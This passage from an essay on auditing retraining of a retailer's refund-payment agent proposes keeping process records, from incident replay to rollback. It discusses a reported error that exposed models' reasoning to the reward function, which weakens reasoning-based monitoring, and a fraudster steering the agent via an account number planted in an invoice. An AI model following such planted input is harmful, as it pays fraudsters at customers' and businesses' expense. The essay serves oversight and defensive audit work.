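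Microsoft recommends charting text before and after tool calls separately, and showing the 95th percentile of the change as well as the mean. Its evidence comes from small experiments that it calls qualitative, and it measured extreme updates rather than harmful actions. The 95th percentile would also miss the refund agent's errors, which occur in 1 in 10,000 cases, far fewer than the 5% above that percentile. After every update, the retailer should measure the probability of a wrong payment on stored incidents, chart the results, and keep the charts for the auditor.

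### Documenting the process instead

None of these methods reliably explains what an update taught the model, so the retailer could instead document how it made the change. The record would cover the process from the incident that led to the update through to the option of undoing it.

| Part of the record | What the retailer keeps | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Conversation, tool results, business rules, exact weights and harness | Replay the wrong payment |
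| Diagnosis | First wrong decision, evidence, reviewer's objections | Check the evidence for the cause |
| Training data | Full rollouts, rewards, settings and random seeds | Retrain without a chosen incident |
| Tests | Limits set in advance and every result | Repeat the tests on the stored version |
| Approval | Who approved the update and what they knew | See whether anyone overrode a failed test |
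| Rollback | Old weights with their matching harness | Restore the old version and time it |

CARE already produces much of the diagnosis and training data in this form. A weight update will never be as readable as an edited prompt, but the record can at least show what the retailer wanted the agent to learn.

Nautiyal's training logs contained only coded fingerprints of the rollouts, not their text, so the study of individual rollouts had to use newly generated ones. One of the training runs had also silently resumed from an earlier, interrupted attempt and mixed the files of both. This run passed a simple check that training had taken place, and only stricter checks for a fresh start and the right number of rollouts revealed the problem. For the retailer's replay training, the right number would be 51,200.

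Even a large developer's process can fail for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning texts to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed it, and a smaller, separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. A written rule against rewarding the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning went unrewarded, and an auditor should ask for an automatic check of what the reward function received. Process records are still useful, since Anthropic's disclosures allowed outsiders to identify and criticize a specific failure.

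The case for accepting such records is that auditors and others with access can check them. They can replay the incident, repeat the tests or restore the old version, and will usually get a similar answer each time. By contrast, attribution scores can reverse when someone generates a new set of responses, and written reasoning may omit the real cause. The legal duties described earlier also concern investigation, testing and correction far more than a model's inner workings.

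The main objection is that a record of the process does not show why the correction should hold in new situations. Suppose two updates both cut the error rate on replayed incidents from 30% to below 1%. One agent has learned to compare the account with the order, and the other to distrust account numbers that customers type into the chat. Their records could look the same. But if a fraudster then puts the number in an attached invoice, only the first agent will stop the payment.

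The retailer can partly determine what the agent learned by changing one detail of an incident at a time. It could move the account number to an invoice, make the customer polite, or replace the fraudulent account with the correct one. If the agent responds only to whether the accounts match, it has probably learned the right rule. But these tests cover only the changes that somebody thinks of, whereas a reliable explanation of the agent's mechanism could reveal weaknesses in cases nobody has imagined yet.

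No available method reliably explains the mechanism behind what training changed in a large agent. Any such explanation would also need testing on new cases, because a model may solve similar problems in different ways. For the refund agent, a complete process record seems acceptable as long as payment limits and account checks in the code contain the loss if the training fails to carry over. Relying on such a record would be much harder to accept for a high-stakes agent, such as one that sets drug doses.
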